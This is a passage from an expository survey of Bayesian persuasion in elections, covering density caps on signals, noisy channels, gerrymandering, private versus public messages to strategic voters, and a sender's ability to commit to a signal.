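The conditions on h are also a case of an old problem of Markov's. *Borel measures with a density on a compact semi-algebraic set* (Lasserre, 2013) describes it as finding which sequences of numbers can be the moments (the mean, the mean square and so on) of a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 whose density is bounded. Hausdorff solved it. Here only the mean matters, and it must equal the prior. The mean is lowest when all the probability is packed between 0 and 1/M, so the prior must be at least 1/(2M). By the same argument at the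 other end, it must be at most 1 − 1/(2M). At a prior of 0.3, for example, no signal satisfies a cap below 5/3.

Korman and McCann (2012), in *Optimal Transportation with Capacity Constraints*, put a cap of this kind on the classic problem of shipping goods at the lowest cost by limiting how much can travel between each origin and destination. According to *Iterative Bregman Projections for Regularized Transportation Problems* (2014), they proved that the best plan ships as much as possible on some routes and nothing on the others. Their cap may differ from route to route, and the straight-line argument also works if M varies with the belief.

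### One threshold

In an example with a prior of 0.3 and a marginal voter whose threshold is 0.5, a sender who only wants to win gets a payoff of 0 at beliefs below 0.5 and 1 at beliefs of 0.5 or higher. A rising line can be below this payoff in two intervals, one from a belief of 0 to the point where the line reaches height 0, and the other from 0.5 to the point where it reaches height 1. The limit on concentration therefore widens the exact beliefs of 0 and 0.5 into these two intervals.

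With M = 5, the intervals must have a total length of 1/5. They run from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 0.6, each with probability 1/2, so the average belief is (0.05 + 0.55) ÷ 2 = 0.3, which equals the prior. The line is 2μ − 0.2. Its height at the prior is 0.4, and v is above it in two triangles of area 0.01 each, so the payoff is 0.4 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.5.

For other caps, let c = 1/M. The two conditions give a quadratic equation for the length w of the upper interval, with the solution

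w = [2c − 1 + √(1 + 0.8c − 4c²)] ÷ 4,

and the sender wins with probability Mw.

| Cap M | Beliefs after bad news | Beliefs after good news | Chance of winning | Marginal voter's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 16.7% | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.342 | 0.5 to 0.658 | 31.6% | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 50% | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0 to 0.045 | 0.5 to 0.555 | 55.0% | 0.015 |
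| 100 | 0 to 0.004 | 0.5 to 0.506 | 59.5% | 0.002 |
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 0 |

At the smallest feasible cap, the sender can use only one density, which is uniform from 0 to 0.6. When the cap M is large, it lowers his chance of winning by about 0.52/M.

The sender loses votes under the cap for two reasons. He cannot make all the bad news conclusive, so some good proposals fail, and much of the good news is more convincing than it needs to be. With M = 5, good proposals pass 92 percent of the time and bad ones 32 percent, compared with 100 and 43 percent without a cap.

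The voter benefits from the excess conviction. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, she strictly prefers to vote yes everywhere in the upper interval except at its left edge, where she is indifferent and which has probability zero. In the units used earlier, her gain is the chance of winning times the average distance between her belief and her threshold. It peaks at about 0.031 when M is near 2.8. Under a tighter cap the sender persuades her less often, and under a looser one he moves her belief less far past her threshold. Full disclosure would give her 0.15.

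Voters with other thresholds can gain too. In the three-type electorate, simple majority rule without a cap gives voters with thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8 average payoffs of 0.06, 0 and −0.18. A density cap of 5 raises these to 0.075, 0.025 and −0.125. A cap on likelihood ratios hurt voters who were keener than the marginal voter, but the density cap hurts only those with thresholds below 0.25, because they would rather accept more bad proposals than see good ones fail.

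The cap also prevents the sender from saying nothing, since silence puts all the probability on the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.55, so the proposal would pass without any information. With M = 5, the beliefs must cover a total length of at least 0.2, so they cannot all stay above 0.5 and still average 0.55. The sender then wins 92.7 percent of the time with his best signal, rather than always. If M is at least 10, he can keep every belief above the threshold and always win.

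How tight a cap is depends on the scale used to measure beliefs. A band from 0.50 to 0.51 covers odds from 1 to 1.04, while a band from 0.98 to 0.99 covers odds from 49 to 99. Suppose we cap the density of the log odds instead, at a level equivalent to M = 10 at a belief of 0.5. Log odds have no lower limit, so the sender can make beliefs after bad news as close to 0 as he likes. His chance of winning can then approach 56.8 percent, compared with 55.0 percent when the cap applies to the density of beliefs.

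### Several thresholds

When a sender wants votes, his payoff is a step function that jumps at vote thresholds. Each step is flat and the line slopes upwards, so if the payoff is above the line at some point on a step, it is also above the line everywhere to the left on that step. The density is therefore positive on at most one interval per step, and that interval starts at a threshold or at 0.

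In the electorate where 60 percent of voters have a threshold of 0.4 and 40 percent have a threshold of 0.8, suppose the prior is 0.6. Without a cap, the sender induces beliefs of 0.4 and 0.8 equally often and gets 80 percent of the vote. With M = 10, the intervals run from 0.4 to about 0.456 and from 0.8 to about 0.844, with probabilities of 0.564 and 0.436. His vote share is 0.6 × 0.564 + 0.436, or about 77.5 percent. The line is above 0 at a belief of 0, so he still never sends a message that leaves him with no votes.

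Under a two-thirds rule, the proposal passes only when the belief is in the upper interval. Without the cap, the sceptics, whose threshold is 0.8, are indifferent when they vote yes. With the cap, their belief averages 0.822 when they vote yes, and they gain about 0.01. The other voters' gain falls from 0.2 to 0.184, because they already wanted the proposal to pass more often and the cap makes it pass less often. Under a simple majority, the proposal passes after every message, with or without the cap, so the extra precision doesn't change the outcome for anyone.

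A cap can also make the sender target more types of voter. In the three-type electorate, with a prior of 0.3, a vote-seeking sender without a cap uses only the beliefs 0 and 0.8. With M = 10, he uses three intervals: 0 to 0.059, 0.5 to 0.518 and 0.8 to 0.824. The cap limits how much probability he can put near 0.8, so he puts some just above 0.5, which was nearly as good a target. His vote share falls from 37.5 to 34.4 percent, but the proposal's chance of passing by simple majority rises from 37.5 to 41.4 percent. The middle interval disappears once M is above about 24. The voters with a threshold of 0.4 never get their own interval here, because the line is too high at that point.

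### Capping the messages instead of the beliefs

A rule might instead limit the density of the sender's messages in each state, but this may not restrict him at all. Suppose the messages are numbers, and their density may not exceed K in either state. The prosecutor can replace his message g with a range of numbers that all have the same likelihood ratio, and the judge's belief is exactly 0.5 whichever number she sees.

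The prosecutor can still use his best signal under a cap of K if the range of available numbers is long enough. Guilty defendants always produce g, so its range must have a length of at least 1/K. Innocent defendants produce i with probability 4/7, so its range needs a length of at least 4/(7K). If the available numbers run from 0 to 1, a cap of 11/7 or more does not reduce his chance of convicting. Below that, his chance is 1.05(K − 1), or 52.5 percent at K = 1.5 and 26 percent at K = 1.25. At K = 1, he has to use every number equally often whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the messages reveal nothing.

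Random measurement error works in much the same way. Suppose the judge reads the prosecutor's number plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The density of what she reads can never exceed 0.4. But if he sends either 0 or 10, she will mistake one for the other less than once in a million times. The error matters only if he has to send numbers that are close together.

With a finite list of messages, noise hurts the sender less as the list gets longer. For example, a channel might deliver each message correctly 80 percent of the time and otherwise deliver one of the others, all equally likely. With two messages, the guilty produce a favourable message at most 80 percent of the time, and the prosecutor convicts 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent of defendants. With three messages, he can treat two as favourable, and half the errors in sending either one produce the other. The guilty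 then produce a favourable message 90 percent of the time, and he convicts 54 percent. With five messages, he convicts 57 percent. Tsakas and Tsakas (2021) prove in *Noisy persuasion* that the prosecutor's payoff rises with the number of messages whenever the noise is symmetric in this way.

They also show that a sender may benefit from more noise, because added noise can change the pattern of errors. Suppose that, in the channel with two messages, a clerk also mistakenly turns a fifth of the unfavourable messages that arrive into favourable ones. The judge then receives a favourable message for 84 percent of guilty defendants and, if the prosecutor never sends one for the innocent, for 36 percent of innocent defendants. That is just few enough innocent defendants for the judge to convict on a favourable message, so he convicts 50.4 percent of all defendants, up from 48 percent. The working-paper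 version, *Noisy Persuasion* (2018), which applies the theory to voting and to cognitive biases, adds that more noise cannot help when the original and noisier channels have a similar basic structure.

If the noise is in what the sender learns, he doesn't need the clerk, because he can relabel some of the negative results himself, as he did with the test that was right 80 percent of the time. *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023) models a platform that has only a noisy prediction of the state. If the platform knew the truth, it could tell users anything it can tell them based on the prediction, and more, so this kind of noise never helps it.

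### Limits on the distribution, and electoral maps

A density cap limits the slope of the distribution function of beliefs, while Augias and Uhe limit the area under a distribution function. Yang and Zentefis (2023), in *The Economics of Monotone Function Intervals*, limit its height by requiring it to lie between two given distribution functions. They use the set of all such functions to describe what a sender can do when a receiver's choice depends on the median of her beliefs.

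Suppose the state is a number with distribution function F. If the receiver's median after a message is x or less, she puts at least half of her probability on states no higher than x. Such messages therefore occur with probability at most 2F(x). The same argument for medians above x shows that messages with a median of x or less occur with probability at least 2F(x) − 1. Yang and Zentefis prove that the sender can produce every distribution of medians between these bounds.

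A receiver who wants to minimize the average distance between her policy and the state does best by choosing the median. Suppose the state is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the sender wants a high policy. He pairs each state above 0.5 with one below 0.5, so that the receiver thinks the two equally likely. Every policy between them is then equally good for her. If she breaks ties in his favour, she picks the higher state, and the policy averages 0.75. If she chose the mean instead, the policy would average 0.5 under any signal.

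The extreme points of such a set of distributions resemble the all-or-nothing densities. Each extreme distribution function follows one of the two bounds except on flat stretches, each of which touches a bound at one of its ends. Unlike a density cap, bounds on the height of the distribution function allow bunching. For example, the sender could put every median at 0.5 by revealing nothing.

Yang and Zentefis apply this to gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts for political advantage. An electoral map divides the population as a signal divides the prior. Each district is like a message, and its mix of political positions is like a posterior. If each district elects a representative with its median voter's position, the possible legislatures are those between the two bounds. When citizens' positions are spread evenly from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, no map can give more than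 20 percent of representatives positions at or below 0.1. At one extreme, all the representatives are to the left of the median citizen and reflect only the views on that side. At the other, they are all to the right.

If the legislature then enacts the position of its own median member, a map can produce any law between the 25th and 75th percentiles of citizens' positions, but none outside that range. For a law to be at or below x, at least half of the representatives must be at or below x, and so must at least half of the citizens in each of their districts. That requires at least a quarter of all citizens to be at or below x. When citizens are more polarized, the two percentiles are further apart, so more extreme laws are possible. The same reasoning gives bounds on citizens' positions based on those of their representatives. If 80 percent of representatives are to the left of some position,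 then between 40 and 90 percent of citizens are.

Geography need not restrict the mapmaker if districts can have any shape. Yang and Zentefis use an earlier theorem of Yang's to show that a mapmaker can reproduce any mix of districts on a physical map, provided that people who live in the same place share the same position. Kolotilin and Wolitzky study a party that assigns voters to many districts, which must have equal populations. This rule doesn't work like a density cap, because the party can draw several districts with the same mix of voters, just as the prosecutor can spread g over many numbers. The counterpart of a density cap would be a rule against drawing many districts with nearly the same narrow majority.

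Real district elections fall somewhere between the two cases that theorists have solved, the median and the mean. If voters' views are fixed, the median voter decides the seat. If a voter's choice also depends on chance, the seat may depend on a statistic between the two. *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching* (2024) notes that researchers can find the distributions of such statistics that are best for a party or sender, but that nobody knows a useful way to describe all the possible distributions, as they do for medians and means.

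## Private messages and voters who ask when their vote matters

When everyone sees the same message, the sender has to convince the marginal voter, and voters with lower thresholds end up more convinced than they need to be. With letters, targeted advertisements or separate meetings, he can tell different voters different things. Each voter still knows the signal but sees only her own message.

### From 60 to 75 percent

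Suppose that two of three voters can pass a proposal, and that all three vote yes at a belief of 0.5 or more. At a prior of 0.3, the best public signal wins 60 percent of the time, as the prosecutor did. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, give a private signal that wins 75 percent of the time:

| Who receives "yes" | if the proposal is good | if it is bad |
|---|---|---|
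| all three voters | 1 | 0 |
| voters 1 and 2 only | 0 | 3/14 |
| voters 1 and 3 only | 0 | 3/14 |
| voters 2 and 3 only | 0 | 3/14 |
| nobody | 0 | 5/14 |

Of 100 such proposals, 30 are good and 70 are bad. Under the private signal, each voter receives "yes" for all 30 good proposals and for 30 of the bad ones, so after a "yes" she believes the proposal is good with probability exactly 0.5, and she votes yes. Under the public signal, each voter also votes for 30 bad proposals, but they are the same 30 for everyone, so each gets three votes when two are enough to pass it. The private signal spreads the same 90 votes over 45 bad proposals, two for each.

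No signal can get more than 75 proposals passed if voters act on their own beliefs. Whatever messages a voter receives, at least half of the proposals she votes for must be good, so she votes for at most 30 bad ones. The three voters together cast at most 90 votes for bad proposals, and each bad proposal needs at least two of those votes to pass. At most 45 bad proposals can pass, in addition to the 30 good ones.

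The sender has to coordinate the messages. Kerman and colleagues calculate that if he draws each voter's message separately, using the probabilities of the best public signal, he wins about 58 percent of the time, less than with the public signal. Some bad proposals then get three votes, one more than they need, and others get only one.

The same counting argument works for any k-vote rule with n voters. If all voters have a threshold of 0.5 and a prior of p, the sender wins with probability p(n + k) ÷ k, or always if this exceeds 1. At a prior of 0.3, he wins 80 percent of the time against five voters under a simple majority, and nearly 90 percent against a very large electorate. With the best public signal, he wins only 60 percent of the time.

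Voters with lower thresholds can support more bad proposals. Out of 100 proposals, a voter with threshold t can vote for at most 30(1 − t) ÷ t bad ones, which is 45 for a threshold of 0.4, 30 for 0.5 and 7.5 for 0.8. In the earlier group of ten voters, three have a threshold of 0.4, three have 0.5 and four have 0.8. If six votes are enough, 40 bad proposals can pass. The first three voters support all 40, the next three support 30 each and the last four support 7.5 each, which gives the 240 votes needed.

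| Votes required | Best public signal | Best private signal |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 70% |
| 7 | 37.5% | 60% |

The strictest voters played no part in the best public signal for six votes. With private messages, each of them helps the sender by supporting a few bad proposals. Private messages also help a sender who wants as many votes as possible, because he can persuade each voter as if she were alone. His expected vote share is 55.5 percent, compared with 37.5 percent from the best public signal.

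In 2019, Itai Arieli and Yakov Babichenko developed a general theory of private messages for two states and yes-or-no decisions. According to Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters: It's Easy to Whisper, It's Hard to Speak Loud*, Arieli and Babichenko found the best private signal for three kinds of sender. The first gains more from each extra yes as more people say yes. The second gains less from each extra yes as more people say yes, and cares only about how many do. The third needs a fixed number of votes.

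These cases differ in which voters should receive "yes" together when the state is bad. If each extra yes is worth more than the last, the sender should bunch them, so that as many people as possible say yes at once. If each is worth less, he should spread them evenly. A sender who needs k votes should bunch them in groups of exactly k. Arieli and Babichenko determined when some public signal does as well as the best private one. Unanimity is a simple case, because a bad proposal can pass only if the strictest voter votes for it.

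### An election that no public signal can win

The gap can be as wide as possible when there are more than two states. Castiglioni and Gatti (2020), in *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections*, have an example with seven voters and three equally likely states:

| | state a | state b | state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| voters 1 and 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| voters 3 and 4 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| voters 5 and 6 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
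| voter 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The sender needs four votes. Voter 7 always supports him, so he has to win over three of the other six, and those three must come from at least two pairs. Each of the six votes yes only if she gives her own state a probability of at least 2/3. No single belief can meet this threshold for two pairs, so he can never win with a public signal.

With private messages the sender always wins. In each state he sends "yes" to the three voters who gain in that state and to one of the other four, chosen at random. Voter 1 then receives "yes" every time the state is a, and a quarter of the time in each other state. After a "yes" she believes the state is a with probability 2/3, so she expects to break even and votes yes. The same reasoning applies to voters 2 to 6, each for the state in which that voter gains.

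Public signals are also harder to design. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti prove that an algorithm can find the best private signal under any k-vote rule in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For public signals, they prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of the best possible chance of winning, unless P = NP. These results assume that each voter cares only about the state and her own vote.

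The best private signal is easier to compute than the best public one because the sender can treat voters almost separately. Whether a voter follows a "yes" depends only on how often she receives it in each state, so the sender chooses one number for each voter in each state, subject to linear limits. With a public signal, he has to look for single beliefs at which many voters want to vote yes. Each voter's condition is a linear inequality, but finding a belief that satisfies as many of them as possible may require trying a huge number of combinations.

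Approximately optimal public signals are also hard to compute. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2020), in *Public Bayesian Persuasion*, look for a nearly optimal signal and allow voters to follow recommendations that leave them slightly worse off. Under a standard assumption about how long logic problems take to solve, the number of steps needed to find such a signal still grows faster than any fixed power of the size of the problem.

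Castiglioni and Gatti extend the comparison to elections in which a candidate must win a majority of districts. The best private signal is again easy to compute. Finding the best signal is hard if the sender must send the same message to all voters, or to all voters in a district, as with local newspapers. Fast approximate methods exist if the sender needs slightly fewer votes or districts than a majority and voters tolerate slightly bad advice.

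These hardness results are about the worst cases among problems with many states. They don't apply when there are two states and voters agree on which is good, because the sender then only has to find the marginal voter.

### When a yes vote matters only if it is wrong

The 75 percent signal is designed for sincere voters, who act on their own message alone. A strategic voter also considers when her vote would change the result. Suppose that voter 1 receives "yes" and expects the other two to follow their messages. If the proposal is good, both of them vote yes and it passes without her. If it is bad, exactly one of them votes yes, so her vote decides. Her voting no does not change the result if the proposal is good and defeats it if it is bad, so she should vote no, even though she thinks good and bad are equally likely.

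Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer named this problem the swing voter's curse in 1996. Kerman and colleagues show that it makes the best private signal fail under every voting rule except unanimity, because in a bad state that signal sends "yes" to exactly as many voters as the sender needs.

Strategic reasoning can also help the sender, and far more than it hurt him here. Suppose he always sends "yes" to all three voters when the proposal is bad. When it is good, he does the same, except that once in 100 times he sends "no" to one voter chosen at random. A voter who receives "yes" learns almost nothing, so her belief stays close to 0.3. But if the others follow their messages, her vote is decisive only when one of them has received "no", which happens only when the proposal is good. She should therefore vote yes. A voter who receives "no" can't change the result, because the other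 two vote yes. The proposal always passes, and this would work even if the voters had thresholds of 0.99.

Heese and Lauermann (2019), in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections*, describe a version of this idea and trace it to Chan, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Pivotal persuasion*, and to Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of Persuasion Toward Unanimous Consent*. Even without clever messages, there is an equilibrium in which all voters vote yes whatever they hear, and another in which they all vote no. The published version of Kerman and colleagues' paper, *Persuading sincere and strategic voters* (2024), points out that the all-yes equilibrium is the best one for the sender and calls it unappealing.

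Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that rule out such equilibria without assuming that voters ignore each other. Kerman and colleagues require that each voter vote as she would on her own belief alone, and that this be her best response if the others do the same. The trick with the rare "no" fails the first requirement, because a voter with a belief of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5 would not vote yes on her own belief.

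### Making sure that nobody is decisive

Under Kerman and colleagues' condition, the best signal sends "yes" to everyone if the proposal is good, and to either k + 1 voters or nobody if it is bad. With the extra vote, no voter is ever decisive, so a voter learns nothing by supposing that she is. With five voters and three votes required, the sender passes 37.5 of the 70 bad proposals, each with four votes. Each voter still supports 30 bad proposals.

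| Voters | Votes required | Public signal | Private, nobody decisive | Private, sincere voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 11 | 6 | 60% | 77.1% | 85% |
| 99 | 50 | 60% | 88.2% | 89.4% |

With three voters, k + 1 is all of them, so private messages bring no gain. In a large electorate, needing one extra vote matters little, and the sender does almost as well as he would against voters who never think strategically.

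The sender does no better if he instead lets voters be decisive in both states so that being decisive is not bad news. With a threshold of 0.5, a voter who receives "yes" is willing to cast the deciding vote only if she is decisive at least as often for good proposals as for bad ones. In the example with five voters, the sender must therefore match each bad proposal that gets exactly three yeses with a good one that gets exactly three. He saves one "yes" on the bad proposal, which would otherwise get four, but gives up two on the good one, which would otherwise get five. Giving up yeses on good proposals hurts him because the fewer good proposals a voter supports, the fewer bad ones she will accept. The two approaches do equally well only if k is n − 1.

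Under this signal no voter is ever decisive, so any vote is a best response. The prediction that voters follow their beliefs therefore depends on an assumption about how people vote when their vote can't matter. Public messages to identical voters have the same weakness.

The seven-voter example still works under strategic voting without this assumption, even if each voter cares about the result rather than her own vote. The proposal always gets exactly four votes, so each voter who receives "yes" is decisive. She therefore learns nothing new by supposing that her vote matters, and she still breaks even by voting yes.

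### Persuading a stricter voter to make use of a lenient one

Differences between voters give the sender another way to gain from private messages. In *Discriminatory Persuasion*, Chan, Li and Wang (2015) study strategic voters who agree on which state is good but have different thresholds. They allow only signals for which more yes recommendations mean better news overall. This excludes the trick with the rare "no", where three yeses are worse news than two.

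Suppose that two votes are enough and the thresholds are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. A public signal wins 60 percent of the time by bringing everyone to a belief of 0.5. The lenient voter, with a threshold of 1/3, would have accepted weaker evidence. The sender can use this slack as follows, again counting 100 proposals:

| Who receives "yes" | Good proposals | Bad proposals |
|---|---|---|
| lenient and middle voters | 18 | 30 |
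| middle and strict voters | 12 | 0 |
| lenient and strict voters | 0 | 6 |
| nobody | 0 | 34 |

The proposal now passes 66 percent of the time. The strict voter supports 12 good and 6 bad proposals, so two thirds are good, which just meets her threshold. Half of the proposals the middle voter supports are good, as are a third of those the lenient voter supports. Every "yes" goes to exactly two voters, so a voter who receives one is always decisive, and strategic reasoning doesn't change her vote.

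The strict voter replaces the lenient one on 12 good proposals and in return helps to pass six bad ones that the middle voter would not have supported. Voters would behave differently if they knew which other voter had received "yes". For instance, the lenient voter would reject any proposal that she knew the strict voter was supporting. Chan, Li and Wang show that the best signal in their model also creates several overlapping winning coalitions that members can't tell apart, and persuades some voters beyond the k most lenient. If all the thresholds were the same, there would be no slack, and the sender would be back at 60 percent.

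In *Pivotal persuasion*, Chan, Gupta and colleagues assume instead that voting yes is a personal burden, which is heavier for some voters than others. A voter may have to turn out, for example, or defend her choice to others. This also defeats the trick with the rare "no", because a voter would bear the burden every time for a tiny chance of making a difference. The sender still does better with private messages than with public ones, and voters with lighter burdens support the wrong choice more often. But he can't be certain of winning if no voter would approve the proposal without being persuaded.

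### Unanimity and unequal votes

Under unanimity, a vote matters only if everyone else votes yes. A strategic voter therefore reasons as if she knew that all the others had received "yes", so keeping their messages private hides nothing from her. Kerman and colleagues confirm that a public signal is best for the sender under this rule, and that sincere voting is an equilibrium with that signal.

Bardhi and Guo study unanimity when a proposal may be good for one voter and bad for another. They compare general persuasion, in which each voter's evidence may depend on how the proposal affects everybody, with individual persuasion, in which it depends only on how the proposal affects her. Suppose a deal needs the agreement of two partners. Out of 100 deals, 20 are good for both, 10 are good only for the first partner, 10 only for the second, and 60 are bad for both. Each partner agrees if she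 thinks the deal is at least as likely to be good for her as bad.

With general persuasion, the sender can recommend all the deals that are good for at least one partner and 20 of the others. Each partner gains from 30 of these 60 deals and agrees, so he wins as often as he would against either partner alone. With individual persuasion, he has to run a separate test for each partner. The best pair of tests approves every deal that is good for the partner concerned and about 58 percent of the deals that are bad for her. Both tests approve only about 52 deals in 100.

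If the second partner instead needs a 75 percent chance that the deal is good for her, the sender wins 40 percent of the time with either kind of evidence. Under individual persuasion, he gives the first partner no information and tests only whether the deal is good for the second. The first partner is willing to approve whatever the second approves, because deals that suit one often suit the other. Bardhi and Guo find more generally that individual persuasion can lead lenient voters to approve automatically, while the most demanding voters get the best information.

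Voters may also have unequal weights, as shareholders do. Kerman and Tenev find that private messages are then very often strictly better for the sender than public ones. If voters act on their own beliefs alone, a public signal is best if and only if some voter has a veto. This follows from the counting argument when everyone has a threshold of 0.5. If one voter has a veto, no bad proposal passes without her support, and she supports at most 30 of them. If nobody has a veto, the sender can leave out a different voter each time and still win. Each voter then supports only some of the bad proposals that pass, so more than 30 can pass.

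Suppose that four shareholders own 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a company, and a proposal needs more than half of the shares. Three groups can pass it, but only if every member votes yes: the two biggest shareholders, the biggest and the third, and everyone except the biggest. If the sender gets each group to pass 15 bad proposals, no shareholder supports more than 30 bad ones, and the sender wins 75 percent of the time. If the company requires two thirds of the shares, nothing passes without the biggest shareholder, so the sender can win only 60 percent of the time.

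### A large election with an unknown electorate

The signals so far require the sender to know exactly how much persuasion each voter needs and how many votes each message will bring. Heese and Lauermann ask what he can do in a large election where each voter alone knows her threshold and also has some private information about the state. Some voters are partisans, who support one side whatever the facts.

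Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in 1997 that, without a sender, a large electorate of strategic voters almost always chooses what it would have chosen if everyone had known the state. This is a modern form of Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, which holds that majorities judge better than individuals. Each voter considers what she could infer about the state from a tie. If ties were much more likely in one state than in the other, everyone but the partisans would vote as if that state were certain. So in equilibrium the race must be about equally close in both states. Since voters' information favors the better policy on average, that policy gets slightly more than half of the votes in each state.

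A public message can't change this outcome. It shifts the voters' common belief, but unless it makes them certain, the theorem still applies at the new belief. Independent private messages don't change it either, since they only add to what each voter knows. To change the outcome, the sender has to send private messages that depend on one another.

Heese and Lauermann prove in *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) that with such messages he can get whatever outcome he wants in each state. He could even make the electorate choose the worse policy every time. The proof covers some equilibrium of the election, not every one, and his chance of success approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

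The sender can make the worse policy win as follows. Suppose there are 201 voters, and policies A and B are equally likely to be better. A fifth of the voters always support A and another fifth always support B. With probability 0.99, the sender gives good information, sending everyone the message "a" if A is better and "b" if B is better. With probability 0.01, he gives poor information. Almost everyone then receives "z", which gives no information about the policies, but each voter has a 1 in 10,000 chance of receiving the wrong letter instead, "b" if A is better and "a" if B is better.

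| Better policy | Information | Messages | Vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | everyone gets "a" | 20% |
| A | poor | nearly everyone gets "z" | 55% |
| B | good | everyone gets "b" | 80% |
| B | poor | nearly everyone gets "z" | 45% |

If voters expect the vote shares in the last column, they vote in a way that produces them. After "z", voters have only their own information, so they vote much as they would have without the sender, and we assume the better policy then gets 55 percent of the vote. If a voter receives "a", either A is better and everyone else has the same message, or B is better and she is one of the very few with a wrong message. Based on the message alone, the odds are about a million to one that A is better.

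She then asks what follows if her vote is decisive. If everyone received "a", the expected result is 80 to 20, and an exact tie among the other 200 voters is almost impossible. If nearly everyone received "z", the expected result is 55 to 45, and a tie is about nine billion billion times more likely. That ratio outweighs the million-to-one odds in favour of A, so she concludes that B is better and votes for it unless she is a partisan of A. Likewise, a voter who receives "b" votes for A. So nearly all the time, the sender tells every voter the truth and the electorate chooses the worse policy.

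A voter acts on the belief she would hold if the votes were tied. Ties are rare in a large election, so this belief has little weight in her average belief and can be almost anything without violating Bayes plausibility.

The sender does not need to know the details in the example, because the same signal works for any prior, any quality of voters' own information and any distribution of thresholds, as long as partisans of one side are not expected to form a majority. Heese and Lauermann explain that voters, rather than the sender, adjust to these conditions. Whatever the electorate is like, voters' strategic reasoning makes the race closer when they know little than when they know the state, and the signal relies only on that difference. The signal also works under supermajority rules if there are not too many partisans on either side.

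### Which equilibrium voters would reach

The same signal also has an equilibrium in which the better policy wins. If all voters have the same preferences, they could ignore the sender and vote as they would have without him, which would nearly always give the right result. Andrew McLennan proved in 1998 that the symmetric strategy that serves such voters best is an equilibrium, and it must do at least as well as ignoring the sender. Heese and Lauermann show that there is also an equilibrium in which the better policy wins when preferences differ.

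They argue that voters are nevertheless more likely to reach the manipulated equilibrium. There, a voter who receives "a" or "b" needs only to treat her message as wrong and vote accordingly. In the truthful equilibrium, the race when everyone receives "a" has to be almost exactly as close as when everyone receives "z", since otherwise a tie would again reveal which message everyone had received. That requires voters to judge precisely how everyone else will vote.

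The manipulated equilibrium is also less sensitive to mistaken expectations. Suppose that a voter who receives "a" expects everyone else to vote sincerely. If they all received "a" too, A would win 80 to 20, so a tie still suggests that most of them received "z", and she still votes for B. An earlier version of the paper, Heese and Lauermann (2021), studies voters who learn only from the sender. In that setting, the electorate can start from almost any pattern of voting and end up close to the manipulated equilibrium after two rounds in which everyone responds as well as possible to the previous pattern.

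These arguments assume that people know how to reason about ties. If every voter were sincere, they would all trust "a", and the better policy would win by a landslide. Heese and Lauermann acknowledge that this assumption is controversial, and show by computation that a sender can still manipulate an election of 199 voters almost every time when 40 percent are sincere. But in the example above, 40 percent sincere voters would cut the worse policy's lead from 80–20 to 56–44, and it would no longer win once half of the voters were sincere.

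A more practical obstacle is that voters may compare their messages. If two people find that they both received "a", they can be nearly sure that A is better, because two wrong letters in the same election are very unlikely. The 75 percent signal would also stop working, since a voter who learns that someone else received "no" knows that the proposal is bad. Heese and Lauermann find that their method can persuade a committee of only 11 people to choose a fixed policy 93 percent of the time. But they note that members of a small committee can talk more easily, although those with different preferences may not tell each other everything.

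The result may also fail when voters disagree about which state favours which policy, as workers in different sectors do about an economic reform. The same method works if the race is closer when voters have only their own information than when they know the state. Otherwise, a tie no longer suggests that most voters received "z", and Heese and Lauermann don't know whether some other signal would succeed.

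Voting costs cause a different problem. A voter who receives "a" or "b" thinks that the race is probably lopsided, so she has less reason to turn out than one who receives "z". If many voters who receive "a" or "b" stay at home, a tie among those who do vote becomes more likely after good information than before, and the inference from a tie no longer holds. In the companion *Costly Participation Supplement*, Heese and Lauermann report that the sender can still reverse the result with no partisans, or very few. Almost everyone who receives "z" then abstains, for fear of being decisive in the wrong direction, leaving the choice to those who received "a" or "b". With a larger share of partisans, the reversal is still possible if voters' own information is poor enough.

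## What the sender must know and be able to commit to

The prosecutor's best investigation convicts 60 percent of defendants only if he reports every result truthfully. When it shows that a defendant is innocent, the prosecutor would rather report g. If he isn't committed to reporting the truth, he reports g every time, and the judge, knowing this, learns nothing and acquits everyone. To design the best signal for a group of voters, a sender must also know what would persuade each of them. Most of these signals are derived assuming that voters apply Bayes' rule correctly.

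### Why a sender might keep to his signal

Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that many senders cannot distort their results. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Prosecutors disclose the rest willingly. A school that adopts a coarse grading scale fixes its rule before it sees the students' work. Major medical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. When a soft drink maker runs a public taste test, everybody sees the test and the result.

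These safeguards leave gaps. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that drug companies can run further trials after a drug's approval without registering them first. They cite a finding that researchers met the one-year deadline for submitting results to the US drug regulator in only 41 percent of the 4,209 trials due in 2018 and 2019. *Brady* also has a drawback for the prosecutor, who must disclose evidence he never chose to collect if an unexpected witness comes forward.

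### What a sender can get with weaker commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gives an upper bound on what any weaker sender can achieve. Arieli and Stewart (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, trace this bound to Bayes plausibility, the requirement that a rational receiver's beliefs average to the prior. This holds in any equilibrium, so the sender can never get more than the concave closure.

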